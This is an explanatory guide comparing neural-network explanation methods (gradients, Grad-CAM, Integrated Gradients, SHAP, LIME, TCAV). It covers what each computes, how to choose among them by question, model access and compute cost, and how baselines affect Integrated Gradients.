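# Choosing an explanation method for a neural network: gradients, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and TCAV

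## The six methods and what each one computes

An explanation method is a procedure for working out what a trained neural network's output depends on. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories contains millions of learned numbers, and an engineer can't tell from reading them why it labeled a particular photograph "zebra". Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to summarize this dependence in a form a person can inspect. Six of the best known are plain gradients, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and TCAV, which date from 2013 to 2017. They compute different quantities, so two of them can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong. Anyone choosing between them needs to know what their numbers mean before asking which method is better.

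### A classifier small enough to run by hand

An image classifier takes a grid of brightness values (three grids for a colour photograph) and outputs one raw number per class, called the class score or logit. A final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Explanation methods usually start from the score. The probability of "zebra" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

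Suppose an image is a strip of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The first layer of the network subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and replaces any negative result with zero, which leaves 0, 0.8 and 0. The second layer adds these values and doubles the sum, giving a score of 1.6 for the class "dark-to-light edge".

Computing the score from the pixels in this way is called a forward pass. The values 0, 0.8 and 0 are the first layer's activations. They also form a feature map, because a single filter produced all three by sliding along the strip. Convolutional networks stack many layers of these filters, with dozens or hundreds of feature maps per layer, and training sets the filters. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced the strongest activations of one such network back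 to the pixels. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. Later layers thus represent things people can name, though on a coarser grid than the image.

A gradient lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Brightening the third pixel by 0.05 raises the score by 0.1, so its derivative is +2. The second pixel's derivative is −2 because darkening it sharpens the edge. The first and fourth pixels have derivatives of zero because each appears only in a difference that came out negative. One backward pass computes all four derivatives by working from the score back towards the pixels, and one pass is enough even for a photograph with a million pixels. The pass can also stop at the three activations, where each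 derivative is 2. Two of the six methods use gradients with respect to activations.

Several methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) bases this idea on how people assign blame, by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For object recognition, the paper proposes an all-black image, whose score is close to zero. The black strip in the example scores exactly zero. An attribution is a score for each input feature (a pixel, region, word or table column) that measures how much the feature mattered to one output. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, shown as a picture.

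### Differentiating, perturbing and probing

The six methods fall into three families. Gradient-based methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM) differentiate the network. Perturbation-based methods (LIME and SHAP) change the input and record how the output responds. TCAV is a concept-based method, which means it probes the network's activations for an idea that people can name, such as stripes. These boundaries are partly conventional. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses the same three families but puts LIME in another group, for methods that build a local stand-in model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give Shapley-value methods and Integrated Gradients each their own family and leave TCAV out of their survey, which covers only methods that divide a single prediction among input features.

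Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, covers a patch of the image, runs the network again, and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. On a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong activation is not, by itself, evidence that the class score depends on it, so an explanation method has to relate pixels or activations to the output rather than only display them.

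The four-pixel strip also shows a weakness of occlusion. Painting the third pixel black removes the original edge but creates a new one between the third and fourth pixels, so the score stays at 1.6. Painting the third and fourth pixels black reduces the score to zero. The derivative at the third pixel was +2. All three results are correct. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while the first occlusion makes a large change to one pixel and the second makes a large change to a patch. A nonlinear network can respond differently to each. A grey square on a real photograph also adds new edges, and it may produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

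### What goes in and what comes out

The plain gradient method takes an image and a class and returns the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues introduced it for deep image classifiers in 2013. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), by Baehrens and colleagues, had already used the gradient of a class probability to explain single predictions of other kinds of classifier.

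Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan et al., 2017) also needs a baseline, because it accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image. It gives every pixel a positive or negative attribution, and the attributions add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

Grad-CAM also takes an image and a class, but it stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and returns a coarse heat map of the regions that support the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016). On VGG, a standard convolutional network of the time, the map has 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it to cover the image.

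*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can explain any classifier's output for a single input without access to the classifier's internals. LIME splits the input into pieces, such as words or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and switches pieces off at random. It then fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs and returns a short list of pieces with weights for or against the class.

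*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes one input plus some background data to stand in for missing features. It estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that measures the feature's average added contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. If either of two pieces of evidence is enough for a prediction, covering one of them changes nothing, so occlusion scores both at zero. Because Shapley values average over orders, they split the credit between the two.

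TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) takes example images of a concept, random images, and images of one class. As described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), it finds the concept activation vector, which is the direction in a layer's activations that separates the concept images from the random ones. It then computes the fraction of the class's images, from 0 to 1, whose class score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in that direction.

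The families overlap more than these descriptions suggest. Grad-CAM and TCAV both take the gradient of a class score at an inner layer. Grad-CAM uses it to weight the feature maps and keeps their spatial layout, while TCAV measures it along the concept's direction and produces no map. *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the explanation software library Captum, accordingly classifies Grad-CAM as layer attribution. It notes that users can overlay the result on the image because a convolutional layer's output generally lines up with the image. Kim and colleagues describe TCAV as a kind of perturbation method because it pushes data points towards a concept.

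SHAP covers several algorithms with different requirements. Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic, so it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Lundberg and Lee derived it by replacing LIME's hand-picked settings with ones that yield Shapley values. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the network's layers. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at points between the input and a set of baselines, and is closely related to the expected gradients of Erion and colleagues in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). Readers therefore can't tell from "used SHAP" alone whether somebody had access to the network's internals.

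### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. TCAV's score is global. The other five methods are local, so a user who wants a general conclusion has to look at many examples.

It is hard to generalise from explanations of individual predictions. Kim and colleagues describe two cat photographs whose saliency maps highlight the ears to different degrees, which makes it unclear how important ears are for the class "cat". Local explanations for two images of the same class may even contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter a great deal across a dataset but hardly at all for a particular input, or the other way round. Their partial remedy, SP-LIME, selects a small and varied set of predictions for a person to inspect, but the person still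 has to generalise from them. A global score, by contrast, lacks detail about individual inputs. For example, a TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes doesn't show which tenth of the zebra photographs behaved differently, or where the stripes were in any of them.

### Purposes and trade-offs

People mostly use these methods for one of four purposes. Debugging means looking for faults in a model, especially reliance on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the label. This leak is very hard to notice from predictions alone but obvious once an explanation lists the ID as evidence. Pixel-level attribution locates the exact parts of an image that led to an output, for instance to show a doctor what in a scan led to a recommendation. Model-agnostic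 explanation is for models whose internals are inaccessible, such as a commercial service, or that have no useful derivatives, such as a large collection of decision trees. Testing for human concepts checks a hypothesis stated in ordinary words, such as that the network's "zebra" score depends on stripes.

No method is best on every property that matters for these purposes. Resolution is the size of the smallest detail an explanation can distinguish, which is a pixel for Integrated Gradients, a superpixel for LIME, and one cell of a coarse grid for Grad-CAM. Speed is the time it takes to compute one explanation, and it can differ widely between methods. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes per image on Inception, a Google image classifier, while a plain gradient map needs only one backward pass.

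Class discrimination is the degree to which a method gives clearly different explanations for different classes on the same input. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. Grad-CAM highlights only the cat for the class "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, produces sharp detail but nearly the same picture for both classes. A sharp map can therefore be nearly useless for telling why the network preferred one label to another.

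Theoretical guarantees, such as completeness, are properties that provably hold for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to guarantees because they found experiments hard to interpret. When a map highlights the background, the method may have failed, or the model may really rely on the background. The concern is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, as opposed to what looks plausible to people. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) regard guarantees as necessary but warn that they may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

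The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example of the resulting problem. A VGG network classifies a photograph of a dog guarding a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Without ground truth, we can't tell whether Grad-CAM went wrong or the network did use the book.

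## Choosing by question, model access and computing time

To choose a method for the greyhound photograph, or for any other prediction, a user first states the question, then checks which methods their access to the model allows, and finally estimates how much computing the remaining methods need. Starting with the question keeps the user from picking a fast method that doesn't fit it.

### Four questions about one image

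The four-pixel strip (0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, with a score of 1.6) gives a different answer to each question.

A user may want to know which pixels would change the score if nudged, for instance to find out how easily a small disturbance could overturn the prediction. The plain gradient measures this sensitivity. Its values for the four pixels are 0, −2, +2 and 0, so by this measure the second and third pixels matter equally.

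Another user may ask what made the score differ from that of a reference input, which is a question about contribution. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. With a black strip as the baseline, the gradient is constant along the path, so the attributions are 0, −0.2, 1.8 and 0, which add up to 1.6. The second pixel is already nearly black, so it accounts for little of the difference, however sensitive the score is to it. Conversely, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a feature can account for the whole rise in a score and still have a derivative of zero, because the score has levelled off.

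Shapley values also measure contribution, and for the same strip and baseline they are −0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. They also add up to 1.6, but the fourth pixel now accounts for half the total. This is because Integrated Gradients brightens all the pixels together, whereas the Shapley calculation switches them on one at a time, and the fourth pixel creates an edge whenever its left-hand neighbour is still black. A user who asks about contribution therefore has to decide both what "absent" means and how to restore the features.

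Grad-CAM suits a user who wants to know where in the input the evidence for a class lies. It multiplies the feature map (0, 0.8, 0) by the average derivative of 2, which highlights only the middle cell. That cell covers both the second and third pixels, so Grad-CAM can't distinguish between them, but this is enough detail to show whether the network used the dog or the book.

TCAV tests whether a named concept matters to a class. Suppose the user collects strips with a step in the middle, and the concept's direction points along the second activation. Raising that activation raises the class score of every possible strip, so the TCAV score is 1.

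LIME doesn't exactly fit any of these questions. Its weights are slopes, like a gradient, but they describe large changes to the input. In practice, people use it to locate evidence when they can't access the model's internals.

### What the model has to allow

A gradient is useful only if a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. A decision tree that splits on age 40 gives the same prediction for ages 41 and 60, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. Rounding has the same effect. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, a guide to the explanation tools in Google's machine-learning service, lists decoding steps, rounding steps and models that combine trees and neural networks as obstacles. If the obstacle comes before the network, as when a model first unpacks a compressed image file, an engineer can compute gradients with respect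 to the unpacked pixels instead.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and TCAV don't work with a commercial service that returns only outputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP still work if the service returns a score or probability. If it returns only a label, most of the altered inputs will get the same label as the original, leaving these two methods little variation to fit.

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose activations keep a spatial layout. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for the Captum library lists a convolutional layer as a requirement and describes Grad-CAM as designed primarily for convolutional networks. The method applies across convolutional designs but not to neural networks in general, so *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for microscope images of tissue, overstates its range by calling it architecture-agnostic.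 Captum's version of Deep SHAP supports only a small set of nonlinear operations, and a network that uses any others needs extra code.

If the most suitable method can't be used on a model, its replacement should answer the same question. Sampled Shapley values can replace Integrated Gradients for questions of contribution, and LIME or occlusion can replace Grad-CAM for questions of location. Sensitivity is harder to measure without gradients, because changing each value slightly in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image takes 150,528 forward passes. None of the other five methods can replace TCAV on a black-box model. A user could paint out the stripes in zebra photographs and compare the scores, but this tests the effect of the stripes in those pictures, not the direction that the network associates with stripes.

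### Counting passes

The number of passes through the network gives an estimate of a method's computation that doesn't depend on the hardware. The table lists this number for one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, along with each method's requirements.

| Method and setting | Access to the model | What the user supplies | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivatives back to the input | Nothing more | 1 forward, 1 backward |
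| Grad-CAM | Activations and derivatives at a convolutional layer | Nothing more | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | Derivatives back to the input | A baseline | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Occlusion, 14 by 14 grid | Outputs | A fill colour | 197 forward |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | Outputs | Superpixels and a fill colour | 1,000 forward |
| Kernel SHAP, 80 superpixels | Outputs | Superpixels and a baseline | 2,208 forward |
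| Exact Shapley values, 50 superpixels | Outputs | Superpixels and a baseline | About 1.1 quadrillion forward |
| TCAV, one concept and one class | Activations and derivatives at an inner layer | Concept, random and class images | 200 forward, 100 backward (example below) |

Fifty steps is a moderate setting for Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that completeness roughly holds and adding steps if it doesn't. This check matters because attributions can change dramatically as the number of steps grows, according to Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*.

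The occlusion count assumes a 16-pixel square that moves by its own width, which gives 196 covered images plus the original. Moving the same square four pixels at a time gives 2,809 covered images. The figures for LIME and Kernel SHAP follow the settings of the benchmark *Playing the network backward* (2026), which used 80 superpixels for both methods and set the number of Kernel SHAP samples at 2,048 plus twice the number of superpixels.

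Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, and 50 superpixels have 2^50 subsets. Captum's exact algorithm goes through every order in which features could be added, about 3 × 10^64 for 50 superpixels. Many orders share the same subsets, so the number of subsets, which Sarpong and Commey also use, is the better measure of the minimum computation. Sampling random orders makes the computation manageable. One order of 50 superpixels takes about 50 forward passes, so 20 orders take about 1,000, roughly as many as a LIME explanation. Treating each pixel as a feature would make sampling impractical again, since a single order would take about 50,000 passes.

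TCAV can reuse much of its computation when the user tests another concept. If a user has 100 zebra photographs, 50 pictures of stripes and 50 random pictures, each zebra photograph needs a forward and a backward pass, and each of the other pictures needs a forward pass as far as the chosen layer. If the user stores these results, testing a second concept, such as "grass", takes only 50 more forward passes, one more linear classifier, and a multiplication for each stored zebra gradient. Repeating the test with other random pictures, to guard against chance results, adds passes only for pictures the network hasn't yet processed. Collecting the pictures takes more effort than the computation, because somebody has to find 50 that show stripes and have little else in common.

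### From passes to seconds

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) timed single forward passes on an ordinary 12-core processor. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, took 21 milliseconds, and the much larger vision transformer ViT-B/16 took 294. At those speeds, 1,000 LIME samples take 21 seconds on the small network and almost five minutes on the large one. Exact Shapley values for 50 superpixels would take roughly 750,000 years on the small network.

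Pass counts predict run times quite well when the passes run in the same way. *Less is More* (2025) reports both for ImageBind, a network that accepts several kinds of input. LIME took 10.1 seconds for 1,000 forward passes, and two other black-box methods took 5.0 seconds for 500 and 20.0 seconds for 2,112. All three took about a hundredth of a second per pass. Integrated Gradients took 2.2 seconds for 80 forward and 80 backward passes, and the plain gradient took 0.09 seconds.

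The broadest recent timings come from *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which timed 13 methods on eight image classifiers with a single graphics processor. At 224 by 224 pixels, the average explanation took 27 milliseconds with Grad-CAM, 32 with the plain gradient, 480 with Integrated Gradients, 1,488 with LIME and 11,011 with occlusion. These differences matter little when studying one prediction, but an audit of 10,000 images would take about 4.5 minutes with Grad-CAM, 80 minutes with Integrated Gradients, four hours with LIME and 31 hours with occlusion.

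Small differences in such tables mean little. In the same benchmark, SmoothGrad was faster than a single gradient, although it does more work by averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Even large differences can reverse between benchmarks. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers aerial and satellite images, LIME took 28.6 seconds and occlusion only 2.0. The most likely reason is different settings, since users choose the number of samples for LIME and the spacing of the squares for occlusion. Nishankar and colleagues don't report either setting, so their occlusion figure is not a reliable estimate of the time needed for a 14 by 14 grid.

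Pass counts also overstate how long Integrated Gradients takes on a good graphics processor, which can work on many steps at once. In *Extremal Contours* (2025), it took 0.099 seconds for ten images, only five times as long as Grad-CAM++, a close relative of Grad-CAM. Explanation methods are slower on language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measured 0.63 seconds per film review for the plain gradient on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, 6.45 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing, which needs repeated forward passes.

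Computing time can be a good reason to change methods, provided somebody checks that the replacement still answers the question. For example, the 2025 study *Beyond Occlusion* looked for a faster substitute for occlusion maps on microscope slides of prostate tissue. It tried class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, because they need only a single pass. An expert who hadn't seen the occlusion maps reviewed 87 slides and concluded that two of the fast methods picked out the known cancer patterns, and that one of them also picked out patterns of healthy tissue. One expert's judgment is weak evidence, but the review did check whether the faster methods still answered the question.

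### How far to trust the published guidance

Captum's matrix lists only the type of model each method works with, the number of passes it needs, and whether it needs a baseline. These facts follow from the algorithms, so a reader can check them. The matrix has no rows for LIME, Kernel SHAP or TCAV, and it doesn't match methods to kinds of data.

Google Cloud recommends sampled Shapley values for non-differentiable models and Integrated Gradients for differentiable ones, especially those with many features. It also recommends Integrated Gradients for low-contrast images such as X-rays. For natural images, meaning real-world scenes with several objects, it recommends XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients attributions over regions of the image. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, the service behind this advice, on March 16, 2026, and will switch it off on March 16, 2027. It suggests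 the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries instead. The advice about methods still applies, but the service is unsuitable for new projects.

The recommendation for non-differentiable models needs no experiment to support it, because Integrated Gradients can't usefully run on them. Google adds that sampled Shapley values also work on differentiable models but take more computation than necessary. Google is right about the computation but doesn't mention that sampled Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can divide the same score quite differently, as they did for the four-pixel strip, so Integrated Gradients isn't always a substitute.

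For natural images, the published support for XRAI comes mainly from the paper that introduced it. *XRAI* (2019) shows a dog photograph on which Grad-CAM's highlighted area starts at one eye and spreads outwards, while XRAI highlights both eyes and the snout as separate regions. Highlighting separate regions is an advantage when the evidence is scattered across the image.

The advice on X-rays is the weakest. Google Cloud calls Integrated Gradients ideal for them and says that XRAI does not work well on low-contrast images of a single shade, but it cites no study. This is plausible, since XRAI first divides the image into regions, which is harder when boundaries are faint, but the available evidence weakly contradicts it. *Visual Interpretable and Explainable Deep Learning Models for Brain Tumor MRI* (2022) judged XRAI's maps the best on brain scans, ahead of plain gradients and a variant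 of Integrated Gradients, and also obtained distinct regions on chest X-rays. However, only 35% of XRAI's maps on one network came close to the outlines experts drew. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, XRAI and Grad-CAM generally marked similar areas of chest X-rays.

An explanation method may be the wrong tool for finding an abnormality in a scan. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on radiology datasets, and every one failed at least one of their criteria for trust. They advise training a detection or segmentation model, which learns to mark the abnormality directly. Users still need an explanation method to see where the classifier found its evidence. For that purpose, the 2026 pathology recommendations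 tell users to benchmark two relatives of Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM on the same model, which is a sounder habit than following any rule about image types.

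## Finding the pixels that matter with gradients and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both give one value per pixel. The plain gradient is computed only at the image itself, which causes most of its problems. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many points between a baseline and the image, and most of its problems come from the baseline.

### From derivatives to a map

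Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear model, whose score for an image I is w·I + b. The size of each weight in w shows how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score S:

w = ∂S/∂I, at I = I₀

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue. To get a single map, the method keeps the largest absolute value of the three. A pixel with derivatives of 0.5, −2 and 0.1 gets the value 2, and the map doesn't show which colour mattered or in which direction.

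A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, not that the pixel raised the score. Simonyan and colleagues expected sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects. They took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then let a colour-based segmentation algorithm draw the outline. They needed the algorithm because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from labelled object positions. Gradients therefore contain information about where an object is, but extracting it takes some processing.

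Without that processing, a gradient map usually looks like scattered dots. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, attribute the speckle to training, which rewards correct outputs but does not constrain the derivatives with respect to the input. As networks get deeper, these derivatives increasingly resemble white noise, so two neighbouring pixels of the same colour can have quite different derivatives. Wang and colleagues describe another hypothesis, that irrelevant features leave some units inside the network slightly active and the backward pass then carries gradients through them. Under either account, the speckle is a real property of the network's derivatives, not an error in computing them. It also makes the maps fragile, because a change to the image too small to see can change the map substantially without affecting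 the prediction.

The maps also differ little between classes, partly because the method drops the signs of the derivatives. Suppose the four-pixel edge detector has a second class, "flat surface", whose score is 3 minus the score for "dark-to-light edge". Its derivatives are 0, 2, −2 and 0, which are those of the edge class with the signs reversed, so whatever supports one class counts against the other. Without the signs, both maps are 0, 2, 2, 0. Differentiating a probability instead of a class score also makes the maps more alike. *XRAI* shows a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the gradient for "cat" marks both animals, because removing the dog would change the probability of "cat".

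### Two cheap repairs

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. For the strip (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8) it gives 0, −0.2, 1.8 and 0, which restores the signs and turns sensitivity into a rough measure of contribution. Sarpong and Commey point out that this is Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and a single step. For the strip's network, the products sum to the change in the output because doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the score. Sarpong and Commey say this sum holds only for linear models, but the strip's network isn't linear. Most trained networks contain constant terms that break the doubling property.

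Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the map resemble the photograph. Black pixels always get zero, and bright areas look important even if the gradients are equally noisy everywhere. Some of the extra sharpness in these maps therefore comes from the photograph rather than the network.

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Myana and colleagues used 50 copies and a noise level of 10%, which they describe as the prescribed setting. Averaging cancels derivatives that flip sign from copy to copy and keeps the stable ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, the average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy copies. This is true only when the gradients keep their signs. A common variant averages absolute values, which can't cancel.

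*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. It describes the result as roughly the plain gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives. The two accounts are compatible, because expanding the gradient of a smoothed function gives such a series. The smoothing account is more useful in practice, because many networks consist of linear steps and ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero). The second derivatives of such a network are zero almost everywhere, so the series adds nothing to the plain gradient, although SmoothGrad still changes the map.

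A smoother map doesn't necessarily rank pixels better. Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet classifiers, using three tests that remove or restore pixels in order of attribution. Integrated Gradients did better in all 18 comparisons. On ResNet-101, for example, SmoothGrad scored 0.18 in the test that restores pixels and Integrated Gradients scored 0.40. These tests favor methods that measure contribution, whereas SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, so the results don't show that it measures sensitivity badly. They are a reason not to use it to find the pixels that produced a score.

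### When the score has levelled off

Neither repair helps with saturation, the levelling-off that leaves an important feature with a derivative of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x can have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.2 (10% of the range from 0 to 2) would give a nonzero result only if the noise pushed x below 1, which is five standard deviations away and would almost never happen in 50 copies.

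Large classifiers behave similarly. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded photographs in from black and recorded the output of the image classifier Inception V4. The score for the correct class rose while the picture was still dark, then flattened. The plain gradient is computed only at full brightness, where the score was barely changing.

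### Integrated Gradients, step by step

For a baseline x′ and an input x, the attribution of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to input. Completeness follows from calculus. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of the derivative times the rate at which that pixel's value changes. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′).

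In the saturation example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average derivative is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the rise in the output.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. With four steps, the result depends on where in each step the computer takes the derivative. The table uses zero for the derivative at the kink, x = 1.

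| Position in each step | Values of x | Derivatives | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right endpoint | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The output rose by 1, so the right endpoints account for only half of the rise. The missing part is the completeness gap, which a user can measure without knowing the true attributions. A large gap means the steps are too coarse for the bends in the function. The sum in the original paper uses right endpoints, and with 40 of them the attribution is 0.95, a gap of 5%.

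Midpoints are usually the better choice, but their exact result here is partly luck. Using five midpoints instead of four makes the answer worse, because one of them falls on the kink and the attribution drops to 0.8.

A small gap doesn't prove that every attribution is accurate, because errors can cancel. Suppose a network computes f(x₁) − f(x₂) and both inputs move from 0 to 2. The output doesn't change, and the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with four steps, using the gradient at the right endpoint of each, gives 0.5 and −0.5. These still sum to zero, so the check passes even though each attribution is half the correct size. Running the method again with twice as many steps reveals the error because the attributions change.

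The whole procedure for an image is as follows.

1. Choose the output to explain, normally the class score. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, and this works too, but the attributions then add up to a change in probability.
2. Choose a baseline and run the network on it. If its score is close to zero, the attributions divide up the whole score of the image.
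3. Create the intermediate images by blending the baseline and the input in equal steps.
4. Compute the gradient at each intermediate image and average the gradients for each pixel and colour channel.
5. Multiply each average by the input value minus the baseline value.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is more than a few per cent, increase the number of steps.

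The check has to come before any processing for display. For example, Sturmfels and colleagues add the three colour channels, take the absolute value, and cap the brightest 1% of pixels so that a few extreme values don't dominate. The displayed values then no longer add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. Dropping the signs can also hide a finding. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to photographs of the retina, the edges of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones. They concluded that the network was relying mainly on the boundaries of the lesions, which an unsigned map would not have shown.

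### The baseline decides what counts as absent

Completeness holds for every baseline, so passing the numerical check doesn't show that the baseline is a good one. The baseline still strongly affects the map through the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, this factor is zero and the pixel gets no credit, whatever its gradient. For example, black pixels never get credit when the baseline is black.

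Sturmfels and colleagues show a killer whale whose black parts stay unmarked when Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline. They also describe a medical case in which the same arithmetic would be dangerous. If a patient has a fatal blood sugar level of zero and a model correctly predicts high risk, a baseline of zeros gives the blood sugar level an attribution of exactly zero.

A white baseline moves the blind spot from black pixels to white ones. In the four-pixel strip, the black baseline gives attributions of 0, −0.2, 1.8 and 0, so the bright third pixel gets nearly all the credit. An all-white strip also has a score of zero, and using it as the baseline gives attributions of 0, 1.8, −0.2 and 0, so the dark second pixel gets nearly all the credit. Both sets add up to 1.6. The edge needs both a dark pixel and a bright one, but each baseline mostly credits the pixel that differs more from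 it.

*XRAI* therefore uses both baselines. In its example of a black beetle on a bright background, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline marks the background and leaves the centre of the beetle empty, and adding a white baseline fills the beetle in. The pair is a clear improvement for dark objects, but it can still miss mid-grey pixels. When the gradients on the two paths are similar, a mid-grey pixel receives a positive amount from one path and a nearly equal negative amount from the other. In the strip, averaging the two sets gives 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, exactly what a mid-grey baseline would give. The paper argues that every pixel has an equal chance of receiving credit because its distances from black and white always add up to 1, but this overlooks the opposite signs of the two amounts.

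Other baselines define absence differently:

- A blurred copy of the image keeps the colours and removes the detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under blurring, so they get little credit, and the map favours edges and texture.
- The maximum-distance baseline sets every colour value to whichever extreme is farther away. No pixel matches it, but it still contains an outline of the original picture and so hardly represents missing information.
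- Random noise has no blind colour. A single noise image will match some pixels by chance, however, so users average the attributions over many noise images.
- Averaging over training images, the method known as expected gradients, compares the input with typical data. It needs more samples than a single baseline before the completeness gap closes.

### Evidence on baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues tested several of these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with either an average value or blurred pixels and measured how far the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise worked better as baselines than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring. When the test instead covered one box at the centre of each map, all the baselines performed alike and only slightly better than a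 map of random noise, and the researchers did not pick a best baseline.

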